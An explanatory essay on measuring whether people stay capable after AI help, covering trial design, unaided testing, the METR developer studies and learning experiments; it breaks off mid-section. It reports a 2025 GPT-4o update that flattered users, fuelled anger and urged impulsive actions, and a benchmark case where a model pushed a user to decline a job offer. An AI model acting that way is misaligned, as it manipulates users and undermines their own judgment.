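# Measuring whether people become more capable after help from an AI

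## What it means for a person to become more capable

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People often do better work with an assistant than they would alone, but they may not get better at doing the work themselves. To test whether they do, researchers need to give them new tasks without the assistant afterward and compare their results with those of people who had other help or none.

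In *Partners in Cognition*, the education researchers Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is using it, from effects *of* it, which appear later, when the person works without it. They also asked whether ability belongs to the person or to the person and tool together, a question people still disagree about.

### One choice, four possible improvements

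Nadia, a nurse, has two job offers. One is a ward manager's post at the hospital where she works. The other is in another city, with a company that trains hospital staff. She spends an evening with an AI assistant, which asks her about money, hours and family, compares the offers and recommends the training company. She takes that job.

Nadia may have made a better decision than she would have made alone. She may be more satisfied, because the conversation was patient and she went to bed with her mind made up. She and the assistant may do better as a pair, judged over many choices like this one so that a single lucky or unlucky employer matters little. And Nadia may have become better at choosing by herself. That would show if, when another pair of offers arrives in four years, perhaps with no assistant at hand, she remembers to ask who left the post and why.

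One of these can improve while another gets worse. If an assistant immediately names the right job, it helps Nadia with this decision but may teach her nothing. If it withholds its view until she has written down an ordinary Tuesday in each job, she may be annoyed and make the same choice, but be better prepared for the next one. Researchers who study learning have long dealt with such conflicts. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, describe performance during training as "often an unreliable index" of whether lasting learning has occurred.

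Work on AI evaluation has begun to distinguish these four things. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want developers to test people and AI systems working together, whereas the usual benchmark compares one with the other. They list the accuracy of the team's results, the user's experience and the user's learning as separate measures. Trattner (2026) makes similar distinctions for fact-checking tools in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. A study may show that users now hold the right belief about a claim the tool corrected, that they trust the tool and that they decide well with it, without showing how they would judge a new claim on their own.

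### Capability as a chance of success

A person's capability can be measured as the chance that they succeed on a new task from a stated class under a stated access regime, which is the list of tools and sources they may use during the test. This makes capability a matter of degree, whereas in everyday speech a person either can or cannot do something.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, defends a similar definition in philosophy. She argues that a person has an ability when she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to succeed. A darts player can hit the bull's eye if she hits it in enough of the situations in which she means to. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the track record, the share of actual attempts that succeeded, which is only evidence of the ability. On her account, the proportion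 required depends on the context, which is a good reason for a test to report the proportion and let readers set their own threshold.

The definition uses the *chance* of success because a single result can mislead. If the training company loses its main contract and dismisses Nadia, she may still have chosen well given what anyone could have known. Even several results leave some uncertainty. Suppose she solves 14 of 20 test problems. The best estimate of her chance is 70 per cent, but the standard error, the usual measure of how far such an estimate varies by luck, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 20, or about 10 percentage points. With 100 problems and the same success rate, it would be under 5. When success is a matter of degree, as with the accuracy of a forecast, the average score replaces the chance of success.

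Jaster's condition about intention also matters in practice. A participant who clicks through an online test to collect the fee leaves a poor track record that has little to do with her ability. An assistant that made people quicker to give up would also lower their later scores, and a tester would want to know whether they had lost skill or patience. Trattner therefore has researchers record accuracy as well as signs of effort and persistence, such as time spent and tasks abandoned.

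A *stated class* of tasks is necessary because "better at choosing" is ambiguous. Nadia may have improved only at comparing job offers, or she may now also compare flats, schools and medical treatments more carefully. When people use something they learned on one task to do better on a different one, psychologists call it transfer, and they describe it as near or far depending on how much the tasks differ. In Trattner's scheme for fact-checking, a near task resembles the practice material in subject and kind of evidence, while a far task calls for the same strategy in another subject. Evidence of near transfer gives little support to a claim that an assistant improves people's thinking in general.

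The tasks must be *new* so that people can't answer them from memory alone. If the assistant told Nadia that the hospital's pension was worth more, and the test asks which pension is worth more, a right answer shows that she remembers what she was told. Paraphrased questions have the same problem but are harder to spot, so Trattner suggests checking test items against practice items for overlap in wording and meaning, with a human reader as a further check.

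What a test measures depends on its *access regime*, the rules about what people may use while taking it. Trattner notes that judging claims with sources and judging them without any are different capabilities, although a person can do either without the AI. Forbidding "AI" does not fully specify the regime. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models help people with dangerous chemistry and biology, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) point out that participants with only ordinary internet access can still encounter AI in search engines and in what they read online. They can also use a commercial chatbot after hours. The rules for Nadia's test would have to cover search engines, spreadsheets, her own notes, the time allowed, and whether she may call a friend who is using a chatbot.

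Stating the regime makes two terms exact. Assisted performance is how well a person does with the AI assistant available, and unaided performance is how well they do with neither the assistant nor an equivalent one. This makes the question that Salomon and colleagues raised less troubling, since nobody has to decide which set of tools reveals the person's real ability. Nadia has one capability with the assistant and another without it, and a test can measure both.

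A person who has just spent an hour with an assistant may do well for a while because she still remembers its phrases. Retained capability is the part of her unaided performance on new tasks that comes from earlier practice and lasts after a delay. Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days as an example, and adds that a one-week test cannot show that effects last for months.

Unaided performance sometimes matters little when an AI assistant is always available. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, do not count someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have gained GPS. On their account, losing a skill disempowers people only when they needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Choosing a job requires all three. An assistant can look up salaries, but the job seeker has to know what she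 wants from a working life, and she needs some judgment of her own to notice when the assistant's advice is wrong. People can also suffer a loss while keeping a skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who lets an AI write a public comment that misstates her views, though she could still have written it herself.

### Kinds of test

Testers can't score Nadia's decision directly, because nobody will see how her year on the ward would have gone, but they can score smaller tasks that go into such a decision if each has a standard to score it by.

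| Kind of test | What the person does | What settles the score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | Produces an answer, a plan or a piece of work | Whether it works |
| Predicting an event | States how probable it is that something will happen by a given date | Whether it happens |
| Predicting wellbeing | Says how she, or someone else, will feel at a later time | What that person reports when the time comes |
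| Checking | Decides whether a proposed solution or claim is correct | An answer that the testers already know |

For Nadia, finding a solution might mean drawing up a household budget that covers rent in the new city on the new salary. For an event forecast, she might predict whether the company will still hold its largest contract in a year. For a wellbeing forecast, which psychologists call an affective forecast, she would predict how satisfied she will be with her work after six months. For a checking task, she would say whether a worked comparison of the two pensions contains an error.

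Some of these standards are firmer than others. A budget either covers the rent or falls short. One outcome cannot show whether a 70 per cent forecast was right, so forecasting needs many questions and a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A wellbeing forecast is judged against the person's own account of how she feels, which no outside instrument can confirm, and the forecast may help bring about the feeling it predicts. Tasks that ask people to check claims depend on accurate reference judgments. Trattner asks researchers to document the evidence for each reference judgment and any disagreement among those who made it, and to include both true and false claims. The proportion of each matters because, if 80 per cent of the claims were false, a participant who rejected them all would score 80 per cent without checking anything.

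### Baseline, control group and random assignment

Suppose Nadia solves 11 of 20 problems before using the assistant for a month, and 14 of 20 different problems without help afterwards. The assistant may have taught her something, but she has also practiced taking the test and spent a month thinking about jobs, and the second set of problems may have been easier.

The first score is a baseline, measured before the help begins. Researchers also use "baseline" for the results of people who never had the AI. The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two meanings, because an earlier measurement of the same people cannot replace a comparison group. Ideally, we would compare Nadia after a month with the assistant to Nadia after the same month without it, but only one of these can happen.

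A control group provides an estimate of how much people would have improved over the month without the assistant. Its members take the same tests at the same times but do not get the assistant. If their average also rises from 11 to 14, the assistant has added nothing. If it rises to 12, the assistant accounts for about 2 of the 3 extra problems, though chance may have affected the result. What the control group does during the month changes what the comparison measures, since people who practise by themselves are harder to outperform than people who do something unrelated.

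The comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with. People who choose to use an assistant may be younger, busier or more curious than people who don't, and any of these differences could affect their scores. Assigning people to the groups at random, by coin toss or computer, means the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and such differences tend to be small in large groups. The comparison can still become unfair if members of the control group use a chatbot or if the people who learned least drop out before the final test.

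Experiments of this kind measure differences between group averages. The Epistemic Transfer Effect, for example, compares later unaided performance after different kinds of practice, and the Tool-Removal Cost compares present performance with and without the assistant. Either can be negative, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift", a common name for such effects that presupposes improvement. If beginners gain and experts lose, the overall effect may be close to zero. Trials of this design also cannot measure how much one person, such as Nadia, gained.

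### Why approval is a poor substitute

Asking users whether they liked the help is far easier than any of this. Developers do it constantly, often with a thumbs-up button, and some use the answers in training. The answers are somewhat useful, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Users' approval can reward a model for flattering them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, whose training had included an additional signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that several changes, including the use of these ratings, combined to cause this. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour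 was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgments or personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than average. This shows that users can approve of conversations that may harm them, but it does not establish that approval and benefit usually conflict. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the study measured mostly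 the potential for harm, although some users did regret sending messages that the AI had drafted.

An assistant's manner affects outcomes less than it affects users' opinions of the help they got. A client's decision to renew a contract doesn't depend on whether the user liked the assistant, and a faulty pension calculation stays faulty however kindly it was explained. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI could help or harm people's grasp of the truth, proposes testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking with an AI about related matters. If they do systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them. Such tests need deliberate effort because, as the essay points out, it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true.

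The other obstacle is time. Kulveit and colleagues concede that recruiting people, obtaining ethical approval and measuring human performance take far longer than running a model against a fixed set of questions. They suggest using simulated users for quick early rounds and real participants for systems close to release. They caution that simulated users probably understate people's biases, fatigue and moods, and should not replace real participants in the final evaluation.

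## Comparing people with and without the assistant

Suppose Nadia joins a few hundred other job seekers in an experiment to test whether an AI assistant makes them better at judging claims about job offers. They are learning to check claims such as "this pension keeps pace with inflation" against the documents that employers send out. Trattner has written a step-by-step protocol for such experiments. He designed it for fact-checking tools, but it suits most skills with right and wrong answers.

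### Trattner's protocol

Everyone begins by judging some claims without AI, which gives a baseline. A computer then assigns each person at random to one of four kinds of practice:

- answer-first AI, in which the assistant gives its verdict and reasons before the participant has recorded a judgment;
- evidence-first AI, in which the assistant shows the evidence and gives the same verdict and reasons only after the participant has made a judgment;
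- active practice, in which participants check similar claims without AI, using the same other sources and getting feedback under a stated rule;
- no additional practice, in which they spend the same amount of time on something unrelated.

An assistant takes over work that people might have learned from, and the active-practice group shows how much they would have learned by doing that work themselves. The group with the unrelated activity shows how people do without the assistant or the active practice. Its members still get a little practice from the baseline test, which is the reason for the word "additional".

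Right after the practice, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, and a computer randomly chooses which ones they judge with the assistant's help. A week or two later, all four groups judge more new claims without the assistant or any equivalent tool. The rules about other tools are the same for everyone, so if Nadia may use a search engine, the others may too. Finally, the researchers correct any false beliefs the experiment may have caused.

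Each phase needs a different set of claims. Researchers rotate the sets, so that the claims one participant sees at baseline serve as another's final test. Otherwise a harder final set would look like forgetting. They should record the assistant's version and outputs, because a provider can update a model during a trial. They also have to decide how often the assistant will be wrong, since participants who see only correct verdicts can't show whether they would notice a false one.

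The test just after practice can teach people something. Trattner's remedy is to excuse a random part of every group from that test and compare delayed scores only among those excused. This requires more participants, so a small study may do better to skip the immediate test and give only the delayed one.

If the evidence-first group ends up doing better than the answer-first group, something other than the order may explain the difference. Its members also had to commit to a judgment, and they may have worked harder or longer. To test the order alone, researchers would have to give both groups the same sources, feedback and chances to revise an answer. Even then, participants who have to open a source may not read it.

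### Two differences and what they leave out

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is a difference between groups in the delayed test:

ETE(c, k) = average of [D(c) − D(k)]

D(c) is a participant's result on a new claim after practice of kind c, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. D(k) is the result the same participant would have had after the alternative, k. The average is over participants and claims. Researchers estimate the ETE from the difference between randomly assigned groups.

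The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) comes from the test just after practice:

TRC(c) = average of [N(c, with) − N(c, without)]

N(c, with) is a participant's result on a new claim, after practice of kind c, when the assistant is available for that claim. N(c, without) is the result when it is not. The practice is the same for both, so only the assistant's availability differs.

Suppose the experiment uses one version of the assistant and produces these invented results, in per cent of claims judged correctly:

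| Practice | Just after, with AI | Just after, without AI | Two weeks later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI assistant | 85 | 63 | 62 |
| Active practice without AI | not tested | not tested | 70 |
| No additional practice | not tested | not tested | 60 |

The ETE of practice with the assistant is 62 − 70 = −8 percentage points compared with active practice, and 62 − 60 = +2 points compared with no additional practice. A company could truthfully advertise that its users learned something, even though they would have learned more from active practice without the assistant. Readers can't interpret an ETE unless the researchers name the alternative.

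Both practice groups could have improved even though the difference between them is −8. If all three groups had scored 58 on equally hard claims at baseline, the people who practised with the assistant would have improved by 4 points and those who practised alone by 12. Retained capability corresponds to the difference between each practice group and the group with no additional practice. On average, it is about 2 points for the people who used the assistant and 10 for those who practised alone.

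The TRC is 85 − 63 = 22 points. In the example, people scored 5 points higher without the assistant just after practice than they had at baseline, so the TRC should not be read as skill that the assistant has destroyed. A better assistant would raise the TRC even if the people using it stayed the same. Trattner keeps the word "cost" for continuity but stresses that the TRC measures what the tool adds now, not dependence. The TRC also doesn't show whether people add anything to the assistant. If the assistant alone is right 90 per cent of the time, participants who score 85 with it would score higher by accepting every verdict.

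Trattner calls a large TRC with an ETE close to zero "verification on loan", because people do better while they have the tool and later do as well as the comparison group. The invented results are less favourable, since people who had used the assistant later did worse than those who had practised alone. Results may also differ with the kind of claim, so Trattner would have researchers estimate the ETE separately for near transfer, far transfer and an intermediate kind, in which the subject is familiar but the type of evidence is new. Each estimate needs enough different claims, because researchers learn little about pensions in general by asking more people about the same three pensions.

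An early experiment by Trattner's team shows how easily a study can fail to measure the TRC. The team assigned 552 adults in the United States to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources, and had them judge health claims. In the test just after practice, both AI groups had the assistant for the first four claims but not the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 69.2 per cent in the answer-first group and from 92.1 to 64.3 per cent in the evidence-first group. Tiredness may have caused some of this fall, and growing practice may have made it smaller. Because the claims with the assistant always came first, nobody can separate its effect from the effect of time, so Trattner does not count these differences as a TRC.

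### People who ignore the assistant or leave the study

Nadia might be in the AI group but open the assistant only twice. Trial statisticians usually advise against dropping her from the analysis or counting her among the people who practised alone. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Chaplin and Dwan (2024), in *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, add a second principle, which is to measure the outcome for everyone who entered the trial. They also say that researchers disagree about the definition, and that some use the name when they follow only one of the two principles.

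People who use an assistant consistently may be more diligent than the rest, so analysing only their results would undo the random assignment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning randomised trials, contains the same warning. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by keeping everyone in the group they were assigned to, but it estimates the effect of offering people the assistant. If half of them ignore it, the effect of using it may be much larger.

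Dropout is harder to deal with because the missing scores don't exist. Chaplin and Dwan distinguish data that go missing for reasons unrelated to their values, as when a laboratory damages some blood samples, from data that go missing because of those values, as when patients leave a migraine study because their treatment isn't working. Learning experiments are prone to the second kind of loss. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in the AI group find the claims hard and don't return for the delayed test, on which they would have averaged 46 per cent. The 80 who return average 66, so all 100 would have averaged 62. If everyone in the active-practice group returns and averages 70, a researcher who counts only the people who took the test will report an ETE of −4 instead of −8.

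Researchers can fill in the missing scores with estimates, but the accuracy of these estimates depends on the assumptions behind them. Trattner recommends repeating the analysis under several plausible assumptions about the people who left, and reporting how much the conclusion changes. He also recommends recruiting extra participants to allow for dropouts. If researchers expect 80 per cent of participants to return, they need to recruit 25 per cent more people than the final test requires.

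### When a test finds no difference

Researchers often report that two groups "did not differ" when they mean that a significance test failed to detect a difference. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as significant. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a higher value can mean either that the difference is negligible or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

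In the invented example, the people who practised with the assistant scored 2 points higher than those with no extra practice. Suppose the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from −4 to +8. The result isn't statistically significant, but the assistant could still have done some harm or a fair amount of good.

To show that two kinds of practice are practically equal, researchers decide what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way. They then test whether they can rule out effects above +5 and below −5, which at the usual standard means checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between those bounds. In the example it runs from about −3 to +7, so the result is inconclusive. With roughly four times as much data and the same average difference, it would run from about −0.5 to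 +4.5, and the researchers could say that any difference the assistant made was too small to matter. They have to choose the bounds before they see the results, because almost any two groups are equivalent if the bounds are wide enough.

Trattner's team ran into this problem in its study of health claims. Of the 552 participants, 474 returned after a median of eight days. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth lower in the evidence-first group than in the answer-first group (p = 0.052). An equivalence test with bounds of 5 percentage points did not establish that the groups were equivalent. The study therefore supports neither the conclusion that evidence-first is worse nor the conclusion that the order makes no difference.

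*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. This guards against false discoveries, but more trials of a given size will miss real effects, so readers who take "not significant" to mean "no effect" will be wrong more often.

### Why users' own reports are not enough

These comparisons are slow and expensive, and they might be unnecessary if users already know whether the assistant helps them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether experienced programmers knew this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would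 take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40 per cent.

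The developers timed their own work, so the measured result also relied partly on self-report. But recording how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken in other circumstances. The study grouped tasks by the coin toss, and developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so the 19 per cent is the effect of being allowed to use AI.

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR believes that AI has since begun to speed such developers up. The developers' misjudgment matters more here, because they had done similar work with and without AI within a few months and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Someone who wonders whether a month with an assistant has *taught* her anything has less to go on, because she can't compare it with the same month spent without one.

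People have reported larger gains since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI made work three times as fast. When several questions asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the median estimates were 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense because AI lets people quickly build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to make, such as an interactive display of their data. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR still considers surveys useful because they are inexpensive and can address questions that trials cannot. But its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

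METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut the original developers' time by 18 per cent and the new developers' time by 4 per cent. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the data too unreliable to show the size of the effect.

The main reason is that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI might have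 helped most, METR thinks the trial probably underestimates the gain from AI.

METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the random assignment, but even more of them might refuse to join. Tests of unaided performance have the same problem, because the people who rely most on an assistant have the most reason to avoid them. A short, well-paid test with fixed questions would probably lose fewer of these people than weeks of work without AI.

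### If the assistant is always there

The developers who refused might say that METR was testing the wrong thing. They don't intend to work without AI again, so it hardly matters how well they would do. As an argument against testing unaided performance, this has three premises:

1. A test should predict how well people will do in the conditions they will really face.
2. In those conditions, they will have the assistant.
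3. A test with the assistant already captures whatever part of their own skill still matters.

If all three are true, testers should score people with the assistant and stop taking it away.

When people care only about the result, it is reasonable to want a test that predicts real performance. Trattner accepts this, writing that "A calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic." He thinks retained capability matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, can learn strategies from the task, will face similar situations without equivalent help, and would suffer from mistakes. But people sometimes want the ability itself. For example, a student of French who uses a translation program for every conversation can communicate but still can't speak the language.

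People increasingly have the assistant available. In the invented results, those who practised with AI score 62 per cent without it, and those who practised alone score 70. Suppose both groups have the assistant for 95 per cent of the claims they judge, and score 85 per cent with it. Those who practised with AI will then average 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 62, or about 83.9 per cent, and those who practised alone about 84.3. An advantage of 0.4 points may not justify weeks of harder practice, so the objection is strong in such cases. It is much weaker if the other 5 per cent of occasions are the ones that matter most, such as an emergency during an outage, or a meeting in which Nadia has to answer an employer's offer on the spot. Trattner suggests that organisations buying an AI system should ask how people perform when it is unavailable, and consider fallback procedures or periods of unaided practice.

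The hardest premise to assess is that a test with the assistant captures the relevant skill. Somebody has to notice when the assistant is wrong, and noticing takes some of the skill that the assistant replaces. A test with the assistant can measure this ability, provided the assistant makes realistic mistakes. But a good score today doesn't show that people will still catch mistakes after two more years of relying on the assistant. A defender of the objection can answer that testers should repeat the assisted test every year. That would eventually reveal a decline, but without an unaided test, testers would struggle to tell whether people had got worse or the assistant's mistakes had become harder to spot.

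So the objection holds for routine work where help is nearly always available and people find mistakes before they do much harm. When a person's job is to check the assistant's work, as a doctor might check a diagnosis, testers need both kinds of score.

### Scoring people and AI as a team

Some researchers think the main score should be the one a person and an AI achieve together. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that reward an AI for doing a task alone will lead them to build systems that replace people. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Kulveit and colleagues share this concern. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising an AI's own accuracy could make the team less effective, because people found it hard to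 predict when the AI would be right.

A centaur evaluation has to specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how the testers score the result. The project's web page, *AI should not be an imitation game* from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, uses a formula from economics, Y = f(K, L), where Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computation the AI may use, and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting L to zero gives the AI's. Testers can also ask how much one more minute of a person's time would add. If it adds nothing, the person is not contributing, and testers could not learn this from the TRC alone.

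This still leaves out learning. A team can score well for years while the person in it learns nothing, and f(0, L) is her performance at the time of the test, whatever produced it. Kulveit and colleagues propose, as a first step, a benchmark in which participants would fix real problems in open-source software. The testers would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with an AI in real time, and people handing work back and forth with it. They would measure the team's results and how often people rightly accept or overrule the AI. To measure learning, they would also give participants an unaided test on separate problems before and after the session. The people working alone could serve as an active-practice group, but the proposal would need a delayed test to show what learning lasts.

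It is hard to find tasks worth testing a person and an AI on together. *CentaurEval* (2025), a set of programming tasks, includes only problems that a person and an AI solve better together than either does alone. Because these problems are designed to require cooperation, they can't show how often ordinary work requires it. They also go out of date as coding agents improve.

Replacing the person with an AI makes team tests cheaper but changes what they measure. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the work. On five of seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the work was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with any of the advice. These results are good evidence that doing a task and helping with it are different abilities, but weak evidence about people,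 who can ignore bad advice, misunderstand good advice or learn from either.

### Benchmarks of the assistant's conduct

Other benchmarks measure the assistant's behaviour instead of the person's performance. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another model graded the replies.

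The learning test, for example, grades a reply to an imaginary student who asks for guidance on a problem and says she doesn't want the answer directly. The reply starts with 10 points and loses 7 for giving the complete solution, 5 for a method that requires no thinking, 4 for failing to ask guiding questions, and fewer for faults such as confusing explanations. In one example about statistics, a Claude model scored 10 for suggesting a small experiment that would let the student discover the reason for herself. An older Claude model explained the reason and scored zero. A high score shows that an assistant will teach when asked, but not that it would teach someone who just wanted the answer, or that a student would learn more from the experiment than from the explanation.

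MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a much larger test that uses whole conversations to cover 809 behaviours, 460 desirable and 349 harmful. For each behaviour, an AI plays a teenager or an adult in six situations and gradually puts pressure on the model, and another AI judges the transcript. Testing ten models this way produces 48,540 conversations. Learning and skill development had the lowest scores of all 14 areas. Models showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9 per cent of those tests and avoided the harmful ones in only 16.3 per cent. In one conversation, a model set out a balanced way to think about a job offer, but told the user to turn it down when the user demanded a definite answer.

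These percentages come from deliberate stress tests, so they don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also acknowledges that its scores measure the assistant's behaviour and do not directly measure effects on users. Behaviour that looks educational may not help users learn. Guiding questions may make one student think and cause another to give up, and a plain answer may teach someone who studies it. Trattner likewise warns against assuming that more work by the user means more learning.

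Benchmarks of assistants' conduct could still help researchers decide which ones to test with people. In an experiment like Nadia's, one group could practise with a model that scores highly for encouraging learning, and another with a model that scores badly. If users of the high-scoring model repeatedly did better in the delayed test, developers would have some reason to rely on the benchmark, which costs less to run, between trials.

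## Finding solutions alone after AI help

Researchers have run more than a dozen experiments in which people practise with an AI assistant and then work without it. The results conflict. Most of the experiments gave the final test within minutes of the practice, so they can't show how much of any difference lasts.

### School mathematics with two chatbots

One of the largest studies, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam that counted towards their grades. Every exam problem resembled a practice problem, so the exam tested near transfer.

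The classes differed in the help they had during practice. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also contained correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

This table is based on results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. The figures are average percentage marks, adjusted for students' previous grades and some other differences.

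| Help during practice | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 per cent and lowered exam marks by 17 per cent, both in relative terms. On a 100-mark scale, the exam loss was 5.4 marks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 10.

Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice marks and then did about as well in the exam as students who had used a textbook. The study was large enough to make this informative, since the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to +1.7 marks. The tutor did little harm, but the extra success in practice led to no detectable gain in the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, points out in Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026)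 that they tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions.

The students misjudged how both chatbots had affected them. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

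On those three problems, the AI group solved 57 per cent and the control group 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped 20 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for the control group.

Some of this gap may come from how the researchers chose whose results to count. To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members while the AI group kept most of its own.

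By a rough calculation, if the excluded people would have solved 30 per cent of the last three problems, including them would lower the control group's average from 74 to about 62 per cent and the AI group's from 57 to about 56. The gap would shrink from 17 points to 6. If they would have solved only 10 per cent, it would shrink to less than 2 points.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time everyone did three easy fraction problems before the practice, when nobody had used the AI yet, so it couldn't help anyone to pass. The researchers excluded people who solved none of the three and, as before, those who failed an attention check. This removed 11.7 per cent of the AI group and 12.9 per cent of the control group. During practice, the control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems. It was removed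 when the AI group lost the assistant, so that both groups saw a similar change of screen.

After the repair, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent. This is a better estimate of the effect than the earlier one, and it is much smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.019), with a confidence interval from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading comprehension practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. After five questions with or without AI, everyone answered three alone. The AI group got 76 per cent right and the control group 89 per cent. So the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, although the size of the gap is uncertain because each person answered only three test questions.

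### Programmers learning something new

While most adults already know fractions, Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something they had never used before in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could write the whole solution on request. The programmers had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

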